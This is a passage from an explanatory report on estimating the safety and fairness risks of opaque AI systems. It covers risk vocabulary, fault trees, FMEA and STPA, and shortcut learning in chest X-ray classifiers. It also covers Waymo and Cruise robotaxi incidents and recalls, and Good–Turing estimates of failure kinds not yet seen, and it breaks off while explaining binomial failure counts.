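# Estimating the safety and fairness risks of AI systems whose workings are not understood

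## What a risk estimate consists of, and what opacity removes from it

Risk estimation is the part of safety engineering that assigns numbers, or at least ranks, to the ways a product can hurt people. Its main methods took shape after the Second World War in aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power, where the engineers who assessed a machine could also explain how it worked. An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes automatically until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Hospitals use such networks to read medical images, and robotaxi companies use them to drive cars, but nobody can give a useful account of their mechanism, the internal process that turns an input into an output. A system is opaque when people can observe its inputs and outputs but nobody, including its makers, understands its mechanism.

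A hospital might use a chest X-ray classifier to score each new image for a collapsed lung, a condition in which air escapes into the space around the lung. Images with high scores go to the top of the radiologist's queue. The classifier can harm patients only through the information it provides and the people who act on it. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis in one city, all running the same software, could harm people directly. Networks in each car pick out pedestrians and cyclists from the sensor data and predict where they will move, and the car steers and brakes based on the results, with no driver to correct it.

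### The vocabulary of risk

Medicine has the clearest definitions. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (van Vroonhoven, *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*). *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) uses nearly the same definition for machine learning as a whole. General AI standards often define risk instead as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The final draft of ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), which gives guidance on machine learning in such products, does not use that definition because it treats it as one for business planning. The table lists the terms needed to estimate risk in the medical sense.

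| Term | Meaning | X-ray classifier | Robotaxi fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A wrong score | A moving car |
| Hazardous situation | A circumstance that exposes people to a hazard | A patient with a collapsed lung waits at the back of the queue | A pedestrian steps in front of a car that has not detected her |
| Harm | Injury, or damage to health, property or the environment | Lasting injury from late treatment | A broken leg |
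| Failure mode | A distinct way of going wrong | Missing a collapsed lung when no chest drain is visible | Missing pedestrians at night in rain |
| Failure rate | How often a failure occurs | Misses per 100 collapsed lungs | Misses per million miles |
| Severity | How bad the harm is when a failure does cause harm | From a longer hospital stay to death | From bruises to death |
| Exposure | How much use there is, and how many people it reaches | X-rays per year | Miles per year, and the people near the cars |
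| Risk magnitude | The harm to expect per use or per mile | Deaths and injuries per million X-rays | Deaths and injuries per million miles |
| Risk scale | The total harm over all uses, including how many people one failure can harm at once | Harm across every hospital that runs the software | Harm across all 1,000 cars |

The chest drain in the table is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. If most of the patients with collapsed lungs in the training images already had a drain in place, the network's score may depend more on the tube than on the lung. The patients it misses would then be those who have not been treated yet.

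A list of a system's possible failures can leave out some of its hazards. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) defines a failure as the inability of a system to perform a required function within specified limits, and stresses that a system can also do harm while it meets its specification. For example, a robotaxi that brakes hard for a plastic bag, as its designers intended, can cause the car behind to hit it.

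ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer split the probability of harm, P, into two factors:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that the situation leads to harm. The split is optional but useful, as invented figures for the X-ray classifier show. Suppose that 1 in 200 X-rayed patients has a collapsed lung, and that the classifier misses 1 in 10 of those cases. A patient with a collapsed lung then ends up at the back of the queue in 1 of every 2,000 X-rays, so P1 = 0.0005. If the delay injures 1 in 20 of these patients, P2 = 0.05 and P = P1 × P2 = 0.000025, or 25 injured patients per million X-rays.

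The classifier's failure rate in this calculation, 1 in 10, differs from P1 because it counts misses per collapsed lung, while P1 counts them per X-ray. A hospital where collapsed lungs are more common would therefore have a higher P1 with the same software. P2 must come from the patients whom the classifier missed, not from all patients with collapsed lungs. If the classifier tends to miss small collapses, which are less dangerous, the figure for all such patients will be too high. If the radiologist also tends to miss the collapses that the classifier misses, it will be too low.

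A probability of harm also needs a unit. Van Vroonhoven lists probabilities per use, per procedure, per device, per hour and within a population, and says the choice depends on the type of device. For a robotaxi the natural unit is the mile, but a rate per mile means little without the operating conditions, which are the places, weather, roads and users the makers intend the system for. In Khlaaf's example, a driving system's safety on a highway in clear weather is no evidence that it is safe on city streets or in a storm.

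Expected total harm grows with the number of people exposed, even when the risk to each person stays the same. At 25 injuries per million X-rays, a hospital that takes 50,000 images a year should expect an average of 1.25 injuries a year from this failure mode, and 400 such hospitals should expect 500 between them. Tan and colleagues therefore treat scale of deployment as a separate risk factor. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) makes the same point about general-purpose AI, where harm from one faulty system could be rapid and global. Failures can also happen at the same time, since a faulty software update can reach all 1,000 robotaxis on the same night, whereas worn brake pads turn up one car at a time.

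### How engineers derive a number from a mechanism

The classic way to calculate a machine's failure probability from knowledge of how it works is the fault tree. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes a backward search. The analyst starts from an unwanted event, such as the failure of a main engine, identifies its immediate, necessary and sufficient causes, then does the same for each cause, stopping at parts for which failure data exist. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them would be enough, and their probabilities can be added if they are small. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present, and their probabilities can be multiplied if the causes are independent.

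Take a car brake with two hydraulic circuits, either of which can stop the car. Each circuit fails with probability 1 in 10,000 a year, and a failed circuit stays unnoticed until the yearly inspection. Braking is lost only if both fail. For independent failures the probability is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸,

or 1 in 100 million a year. Now add a shared cause, such as contaminated fluid that a garage pours into both circuits, with a probability of 1 in a million a year. Either route ends in a car without brakes, so the two terms add:

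10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁶ = 1.01 × 10⁻⁶.

The shared cause makes up 99% of the total. A third circuit would shrink the first term to 10⁻¹² but leave the total at about 1 in a million, so the money would be better spent on the fluid.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In a NASA example, three redundant parts each fail with probability 1 in 1,000. If they fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 1 in a billion. If just 1% of failures stem from a cause that all three parts share, the probability is 10,000 times higher, at 1 in 100,000. The brake example also puts the shared cause at 1% of a single circuit's failure rate, which is, if anything, low. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025) puts the typical share at a tenth of all failures, which would raise the brake's total to about 1 in 100,000 a year. Based on experience at commercial nuclear plants,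 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, counts common-cause failures among the significant reasons why safety systems are unavailable.

The brake calculation required knowing what the parts are, how often each one fails, how their failures combine, and what they have in common. NASA states that a fault tree succeeds only if the analyst understands the system clearly and completely. More detail does not always help, however. A valve can be divided into over a hundred pieces, but the handbook advises against doing so because hardly any failure data exist at that level of detail.

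### Why nobody can write this calculation for a neural network

Suppose an analyst tries the same with a robotaxi's pedestrian detector. The unwanted event is that the network detects no one when someone is crossing the road, and the analyst must find its immediate causes. The parts of the network are its weights, often millions of them, and none has broken. Each one multiplies its input just as it did on the previous thousand frames, when the output was right. There is no table of failure rates for weights, and it is hard to see what one would contain, because a single weight has no function of its own at which it could fail. The analyst also cannot draw the gates, because nobody knows which combinations of weights make the network miss a pedestrian, so the tree contains only the unwanted event.

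Part of this difficulty is common to all software. Khlaaf notes that hardware methods assume random failures, such as radiation damage to a component, while software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause in the design and recur until someone changes it. Programmers of conventional code can at least read the design, and can sometimes prove that a given failure will not happen. Many of the techniques they use for this do not carry over to neural networks, because the design of a learning system specifies how it learns but not what it will learn.

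Redundancy is also harder to rely on. A second copy of the same detector is useless as a backup because both copies fail on the same frames. Two networks with different designs and different training data should do better, but how much better depends on how often they fail on the same frames, and nobody can work that out from how the networks were built.

Probability still applies to a typical image classifier, even though it gives the same score to the same image every time, because it is uncertain which patients the classifier will be used on. An assessor can count failures to estimate the share of patients on whom it fails. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) proposes dedicated reliability models for learned components and uses their results in a larger argument about the whole system. However, a count doesn't explain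 failures as a fault tree does. An engineer can alter the affected term in a fault tree when brake fluid or road temperature changes, but the count has no term for the scanner to alter when the classifier moves to a hospital with different scanners. Accuracy is usually tested on examples that the developers held back from training. This test assumes that the cases in use will resemble the training cases, which Tan and colleagues observe is often false.

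The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) reports no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability of software failure, and suggests setting it to 1 and estimating the other factors where possible. For the X-ray classifier, this means assuming that it misses every collapsed lung. P1 rises to 1 in 200, and the estimate rises from 25 injuries per million X-rays to 250. This is an upper bound for this failure mode, and it is the same however good the classifier is. ISO's draft goes further for machine learning and recommends that manufacturers judge risk by severity alone when nobody can estimate the probability of harm.

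### Kinds of opacity

The phrase "black box" covers several obstacles, which affect a risk estimate in different ways. The sociologist Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification, summarised in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), lists corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the scale and complexity of the system itself. Secrecy is the easiest to remove, because a manufacturer can give the hospital every weight and every line of code. The hospital's engineers will then understand the classifier as well as the manufacturer does, but the manufacturer hardly understands it either. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes networks as fully transparent in the mathematical sense, since the whole formula can be inspected. But people generally can't interpret the formula in terms of what it is about, such as lungs or pedestrians.

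Size is harder to separate from opacity, but size alone cannot explain it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) attributes the difficulty of explaining outputs to the number of parameters, which exceeds what human short-term memory can hold. An airliner also has too many parts to hold in short-term memory, yet engineers can calculate its risks because each part has a known function and they can work through one subsystem at a time. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, draw a more useful distinction. A system is opaque in practice if a competent person could follow it but faces too many connections, or too little time before the next version replaces it. It is opaque in principle if no one is in a position to understand it, for instance because training has set part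 of the program and nobody knows what the resulting parts do. They hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. "In principle" may be too strong, since one of their grounds is mathematics that nobody has worked out yet.

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network has inference opacity if experts cannot tell by inspecting it why it gave a particular output for a given input. It has training opacity if they cannot tell why the training data led to the weights it has. The training procedure itself is well understood, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that students in a first machine-learning class often program it themselves. But Hatherley and colleagues explain that the result is very sensitive to small changes in the data, even to the order in which the examples arrive. *How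 Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) compares training to the complex systems of natural science, in which feedback and sensitivity to starting conditions prevent prediction.

Inference opacity and training opacity weaken a risk estimate in different ways. Because of inference opacity, the hospital cannot work out in advance which images its classifier will get wrong. Training opacity matters when the robotaxi company retrains its pedestrian detector on another month of driving. The company knows exactly what it changed in the data, but it cannot deduce which old failure modes have gone or which new ones have appeared, so last month's failure rate strictly applies only to the network as it was before retraining.

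### Three answers

There are three views on how much of the risk an assessor can still estimate when a system is opaque. The first is that outcome data are enough, because with enough patients or miles, the count of failures and injuries gives the risk, however the system works internally. The second is that no estimate should be trusted without an understanding of the mechanism, because assessors can't use a count from past cases to predict what will happen in a case that differs from them. Hatherley and colleagues report that some experts would ban black boxes from high-stakes decisions. The third is that assessors can measure some components of the risk from outside, perhaps the rate of common failures in familiar conditions, but not others, perhaps the rate of very rare failures or of failures in new conditions.

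## Listing the ways an opaque system can fail

Whichever of the three views is right, an assessor must know which failures to look for before counting them. Safety engineers have several procedures for listing possible failures. Some start from the system's parts and trace each fault to the harm it could cause. Others start from the harm, or from the system's job, and work back. Engineers can use either approach for a car brake because they know both its parts and its job, but they need the second for a neural network because they know only its job.

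### Starting from the parts

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst writes down how each part or process step could fail, what would happen if it did, what could cause the failure and what would reveal it. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes how analysts score each failure mode on scales of 1 to 10 and combine the scores into a risk priority number, which determines what to fix first. A leaking brake hose might score 9 for severity, 2 for frequency and 3 for the chance of going unnoticed, giving a risk priority number of 9 × 2 × 3 = 54.

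*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies FMEA to a medical workflow that contains a learned model. For the X-ray classifier, the steps would be taking the image, sending it, scoring it, sorting the queue and reading the image. Anyone who knows the hospital can fill in most of the rows, such as an image carrying the wrong patient's name or a cable coming loose. For a wrong prediction, however, the paper lists only hardware failure, an unstable model and an improper input as causes. Hardware failures are rare and easy to notice. The other two are placeholders, because the hospital can't use them to work out which patients the classifier will miss. The analyst must also enter a frequency, on a scale from below 0.01% to above 5%, but can base it only on test results.

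Car makers face the same problem under ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, which requires an analysis such as FMEA. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argues that mistakes in a network's layout, training method or training data can only raise its error rate, so they all lead to one failure mode, an incorrect output for some input. The paper concludes that learned components need no special failure analysis, since most software fails in this way too. That may satisfy the standard, but a single failure mode doesn't help a tester decide whether to test for pedestrians in rain or cyclists at dusk. Khlaaf rejects FMEA for AI altogether because it is a hardware method and omits failures that emerge from the system as a whole.

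A recent proposal, "AI-FMEA", fills the gap with entries that apply to learned models in general. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists brittleness, miscalibration (scores that do not match real frequencies), hallucination and shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data. These entries come from experience with other networks, not from inspecting the one being assessed. They are still useful because an entry like "shortcut learning" will prompt someone to look for shortcuts, but they don't identify the particular shortcut a model uses, such as a chest drain in an X-ray.

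### Starting from the job

The engineer Nancy Leveson designed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to cover accidents in which every part works as it should. Its premise, as *RL-STPA* (2026) explains, is that accidents result from inadequate control and not just from chains of broken parts. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls what, and what feedback each controller gets. The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions, works out why each might occur, and writes requirements to prevent those actions.

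*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) sets out the fixed pattern used to search for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because the controller gives it when it is not safe to do so, fails to give it when it is needed, gives it too early or too late, or continues it for the wrong length of time. The table applies this pattern to a robotaxi that meets a stopped school bus and to the X-ray classifier.

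| Problem with the action | Robotaxi: "drive on" | Classifier: "move to the top of the queue" |
|---|---|---|
| Given wrongly | The car passes while children are boarding | A healthy patient's image delays a sick patient's |
| Omitted | The car stays put after the bus has left and blocks an ambulance | A collapsed lung waits at the back |
| Mistimed | The car sets off before the last child has crossed | The score arrives after the radiologist's shift |
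| Wrong duration | The car stops again halfway past the bus | The flag disappears before anyone reads the image |

An analyst can fill in every cell without knowing how the network works internally, because the entries describe what the car or the classifier does and in what circumstances. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) defines the hazards of learned software in the same way, for example as a system producing faulty information. An analyst can also use STPA to examine the people around the system, because it covers missing or late feedback and wrong beliefs about how the system behaves. The hospital's list might therefore include a radiologist who takes a low score to mean that the lung is fine.

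Opacity makes it hard for the analyst to work out why an unsafe action might occur. A company can investigate and guard against a cause such as "the remote assistant misread the video", but "the network did not recognise the stop arm" only restates the failure. *RL-STPA* notes that the steps of STPA map clearly onto engineered components, but that analysts must reinterpret them when the controller is a trained network. STPA also looks at worst cases, so it produces no probabilities. It takes a lot of expert labour, and so far mainly fields such as aviation use it.

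### Scenarios that nobody has thought of

Since 2022 the car industry has had a standard, ISO 21448, for the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It covers dangers that involve no malfunction, such as a working camera facing a low sun. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard sorts driving scenarios into four classes, according to whether the maker knows about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. The aim is to shrink the class of scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous.

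To find hazardous scenarios, engineers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that set off the hazardous behaviour. An annex to the standard suggests using STPA to find them, and *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) applies it to an autonomous vehicle. The analyst can use the control diagram to identify a hazardous behaviour such as "the car does not brake for a pedestrian", but needs knowledge of cameras and streets to identify triggering conditions such as low sun or a reflecting wet road. That knowledge is only a rough guide for a neural network, because training may have made the network sensitive to things no engineer would suspect.

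ISO 21448 treats an incomplete list as normal. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), makers must explicitly evaluate the risk from known scenarios and use statistical tests to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. According to the standard, the size of a class reflects how many scenarios it contains, not how risky they are. One unknown scenario that comes up every day can do more harm than a thousand that each come up once in ten years. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that makers must also keep monitoring their cars after release, partly to check whether they estimated the remaining risk correctly. None of these duties depends on knowing how the network works.

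Simulation can turn some unknown scenarios into known ones. Engineers describe a driving situation by a set of adjustable quantities, such as a pedestrian's speed, the distance at which she steps out, the light and the rain. A simulator runs the driving software and records how close the car came to hitting her. A search program then adjusts the quantities to bring the car closer, until it finds a crash. Testing every combination would take too long. Ten quantities with ten values each make 10 billion combinations, which would take 317 years to run at one second each.

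Such a search needs only the software's inputs and outputs, so it works on an opaque system. But it varies only what someone chose to vary, and a simulator without school buses can't show how the car behaves around one. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* interprets the standard as requiring, for fully automated driving, that the generated scenarios cover the real world. Opacity makes it harder to tell whether they do, because engineers don't know which details of an image affect the network's output and therefore which details the simulator must get right.

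### Shortcuts in chest X-ray models

An analyst using STPA can list the failure "low score for a patient with a collapsed lung", but can't use it to add the condition "when there is no chest drain". Researchers found that more specific failure, and several like it, by examining trained networks' errors.

An early case is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815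 on images from Indiana.

Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). A rule that ranked patients only by hospital therefore reached an AUC of 0.861. A network could exploit the same difference, because X-rays contain clues to where they were taken, such as the labels that mark the left or right side of the body. The team trained a second network to recognise the hospital, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images.

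The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the figure of 0.815 is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885). The team got better evidence by controlling how common pneumonia was in the training images. When the rates were equal at the two training hospitals, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from those hospitals. When the rates differed tenfold, its score rose on images from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana.

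In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that COVID-19 detectors also relied on features unrelated to the disease. The detectors looked accurate but failed in new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues warn that even a test at another hospital does not rule out a shortcut, since the shortcut may work there too.

A radiologist discovered the chest drain problem by looking through the mistakes of a publicly available network and noticing that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues then labelled the drains in the test images and measured an AUC of 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2019). The overall AUC of 0.87 hid this difference because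 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain. The network therefore did worse on untreated patients, for whom a collapsed lung can be fatal.

A person reviewing a system's mistakes by eye has to spot a pattern in them, and a rare subgroup may produce too few mistakes to form one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried labelling subgroups in advance, and found that a network for detecting hip fractures had a sensitivity (the share of true cases that a test detects) of 0.900 for subtle fractures, against 0.981 overall. This method can't find a subgroup that nobody has thought of.

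A clustering algorithm, which sorts images into groups of similar ones, can find subgroups that nobody thought of in advance. The team applied one to the numbers that the network computes just before its final score. Among images of collapsed lungs, 17% showed a drain in the cluster with many errors, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. On bone X-rays, though, the same algorithm hardly separated the subgroups that the team already knew about. The method requires access to the inside of the network but no understanding of it. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) used a similar automatic search to find the drain shortcut again in two datasets, and attributed much of the gap in performance between men and women to that shortcut.

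Newer models still have this problem. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that models that take in both images and text can have good average accuracy but fail badly on a particular diagnosis.

### Fifteen subgroups and what they had in common

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (October 2026), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues compared subgroups that an algorithm had found with subgroups taken from patient records. They used 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed records, and trained a network on most of them to recognise an enlarged heart. The network classified 87% of the 22,281 test images correctly but detected only 47% of the enlarged hearts.

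The clustering algorithm received the classifier's prediction for each image and a numerical description of the image from CLIP, a separate network that OpenAI trained on ordinary pictures and their captions. It sorted the images into 15 subgroups, a number the team had fixed beforehand. Because the algorithm used nothing from inside the classifier, a hospital could apply it to a product whose weights are secret. For comparison, the team formed 17 subgroups from recorded features such as age, sex, race, other diseases and the angle of the X-ray.

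| | 15 subgroups from clustering | 17 recorded subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Images per subgroup | 223 to 4,354 | 711 to 18,894 |
| Share with an enlarged heart | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |
| Accuracy | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| AUC | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.88 |

The study's abstract gives 0.90 as the highest accuracy among the clustered subgroups, while its detailed results give 0.92. With either figure, accuracy varies much more across the clusters than across the recorded subgroups. Accuracy differed from that on the remaining images by more than chance would explain in 11 of the 15 clusters and 8 of the 17 recorded subgroups.

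Part of this contrast follows from the method. Smaller groups vary more by chance, and an algorithm that sorts images partly by the network's predictions can group the positive predictions together. That seems to have happened in subgroup A5, which has both the lowest accuracy and the highest sensitivity. The network classified almost every heart in A5 as enlarged, so it detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but identified only 2% of the others as normal. About 61% of the patients in A5 have an enlarged heart, so the accuracy is 0.61. A hospital would want to know that the network is wrong about four in ten of these patients, but A5 may reflect the network's scores more than any kind of patient.

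Other gaps are harder to explain this way. The algorithm found a subgroup of mostly heavy men, A0, in which the network detected 10% of the enlarged hearts, although with so few cases the true figure could be as high as 20%. Splitting the test set by sex alone would not have revealed this, because the network detected 48% of enlarged hearts in men and 46% in women.

Bissoto and colleagues compared each subgroup's records with those of all other patients to find out what its members had in common. Several subgroups consisted largely of X-rays taken from the side, and one, A10, contained many patients with pacemakers. When the team retrained the network to do better on A10, its balanced accuracy in pacemaker cases (the average of its accuracy on enlarged and on normal hearts) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The team had pacemaker labels for only 200 test images, so the gain may be due to chance.

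Some subgroups remained unexplained. The network detected 22% of the enlarged hearts in A6, less than half its overall rate, and no recorded feature clearly distinguished these patients. In A5, scores were still inflated after the team accounted for every recorded feature. A4 and A14 had nearly the same description, patients with devices such as tubes, yet sensitivity was 0.39 in A4 and 0.15 in A14. A hospital can still send patients in such subgroups to a specialist, as the study recommends, because the algorithm can assign a new patient to a subgroup that nobody can describe. But without a description, nobody can predict whether another hospital will have more or fewer of these patients.

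The result also depends on which network describes the images. When the team replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images and text, four of the 15 subgroups were associated with lung diseases, compared with none before, and the association with body weight disappeared. Using the classifier's own internal features has a drawback too. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that networks learn during training to disregard irrelevant variation, so clusters based on these features may not show failures caused by how a scanner took the image. Bissoto and colleagues did check their algorithm on X-rays to which they had added two artificial marks, and it separated all four combinations, but they had deliberately chosen marks that strongly affected the classifier.

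### Failures found on the road

For robotaxis, many failure modes are added to the list only after an incident. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet, as Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* recounts. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and Cruise recalled its software in November.

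Pulling over after a crash is usually right, but in STPA's terms, it was a control action that the software gave when it should not have. An analyst could have written down "pulls over with a person under the car" without knowing anything about the networks, though that is easier to say in hindsight. A rule against moving after a crash can also fail. In November 2025, a teenager in Arizona got out of a moving robotaxi operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. The car ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

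Drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, Waymo explains that its cars' software already had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on with the stop arm still out. The feature had not caused this before the update. An FMEA that examined the feature and the prediction software separately could easily have missed the conflict, whereas STPA is meant to find unsafe interactions between parts that work.

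Waymo's engineers could trace the cause because the two functions had separate, known jobs. If the same conflict had arisen inside a single network, they would have seen the behaviour but probably could not have explained it.

The first known event was on September 22. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after media reports. It judged that similar incidents had likely already happened, partly because, by its figures, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and November 17 and filed the recall on December 10. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

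The incidents continued after the update. According to The Robot Report, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, five of them after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, lists the case as under investigation. The outcome was the same as in the autumn, but the failure mode was different, and a correct answer from the assistant might have kept the car from passing the bus.

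In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after the software update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency wants to know whether the update was an adequate remedy and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). A count of passed buses can't show whether the later incidents came from an old failure mode that survived the update or a new one that looks the same to an observer.

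Waymo's list has grown in other ways. In 2026 it recalled software that NHTSA said could let cars drive into standing water on faster roads, and software that could let them enter closed freeway construction zones at speed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that in November the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

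Reporting rules also affect which failure modes come to light. Understanding AI sorted 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and only four were cases of mixed or unclear fault outside the common patterns. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always driving too cautiously, such as by stopping in a freeway lane. Someone who read only these reports would have concluded that the cars' problem was excessive caution, but in the same months they were also driving past stopped school buses. Outsiders learn even less about Tesla's robotaxis, because Tesla redacts the descriptions of what happened from its crash reports.

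### Estimating what the list leaves out

Incident records contain some information about the failures that are missing from them. Suppose that a robotaxi company has sorted 10,000 incidents into kinds, and that 40 of these kinds occurred exactly once. A formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the probability that the next incident will be of a new kind:

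P(new kind) ≈ N₁ / N

N is the number of incidents and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Here the estimate is 40 / 10,000, or 0.4%.

The formula works because the next incident can be treated like one removed from the record at random. The removed incident's kind is missing from the rest only if it was the only one of its kind, which is true of 40 incidents in 10,000. The next incident should be of a new kind about as often. If the company has one incident per 10,000 miles, it should expect a new kind about every 2.5 million miles. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would cover that in about nine days.

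*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) addresses the general problem of estimating the probability that the next observation is of a kind seen exactly *k* times so far. The Good–Turing estimate is (*k* + 1) × N*ₖ*₊₁ / N, where N*ₖ*₊₁ is the number of kinds seen *k* + 1 times. If 25 kinds of incident occurred twice, the probability that the next incident is of a kind the company has seen only once is about 2 × 25 / 10,000 = 0.5%. Adding the 0.4% for new kinds gives a probability of about 0.9% that the next incident is of a kind the company has seen at most once.

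*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts this reasoning to deployed machine learning systems. It estimates how much of a system's use will involve situations that have fewer than a minimum number of examples in the data. A hospital could apply this to combinations of scanner, patient group and disease, and have a radiologist read the images first whenever the classifier has very few test results for a combination.

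A related formula from ecology, which Anne Chao published in 1984, gives a lower bound for the number of species a survey has missed. The bound is N₁² / (2 × N₂), where N₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. For the robotaxis it is 40² / (2 × 25) = 32, so at least 32 kinds of incident would still be missing from the list, although together they would make up only about 0.4% of incidents.

These figures depend on how finely the analyst sorts the incidents. If the analyst splits "missed a pedestrian at night" into one kind for rain and another for dry roads, more kinds will have occurred only once. A very fine scheme with 400 such kinds would raise the estimate from 0.4% to 4% for the same incidents. The analyst therefore has to settle on a scheme before counting, ideally one in which incidents of the same kind call for the same remedy. For an opaque system, the analyst has to guess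 which incidents those are, since incidents that look alike can have different causes.

The formula also assumes that the next incident will come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. Waymo's software release of August 2025 broke that assumption. No record of earlier incidents, however long, could have shown how often cars would soon drive on in front of school buses, because the new software introduced the cause. Moving to a city with snow would break the assumption too. The formula also treats incidents as independent, which they would not be if a single fault caused many at once.

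The estimate also doesn't measure severity. The 0.4% of incidents that are new could all be scratched bumpers or could include another person dragged under a car. If they were on average as harmful as the known kinds, they would account for 0.4% of the total harm. If they were 100 times as harmful, they would account for 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.996), or about 29%.

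## Estimating how often the system fails from tests and from use

After listing the ways a system can fail, an assessor still needs to estimate how often each failure happens. When the system's workings are not understood, the assessor has to do this by counting failures in tests or in use. Counting requires many cases, especially when the failure is rare.

### From a count to a rate

Suppose that a hospital tests its X-ray classifier on 100 images of collapsed lungs and the classifier misses 10. The natural estimate of the miss rate is 10%, but another 100 patients would probably give a different count. If the classifier has the same probability p of missing each collapsed lung, independently of the others, the probability of exactly k misses in n cases is given by the binomial formula:

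P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The part in square brackets is the number of ways to choose which k patients the classifier misses, and the rest is the probability of each such choice.

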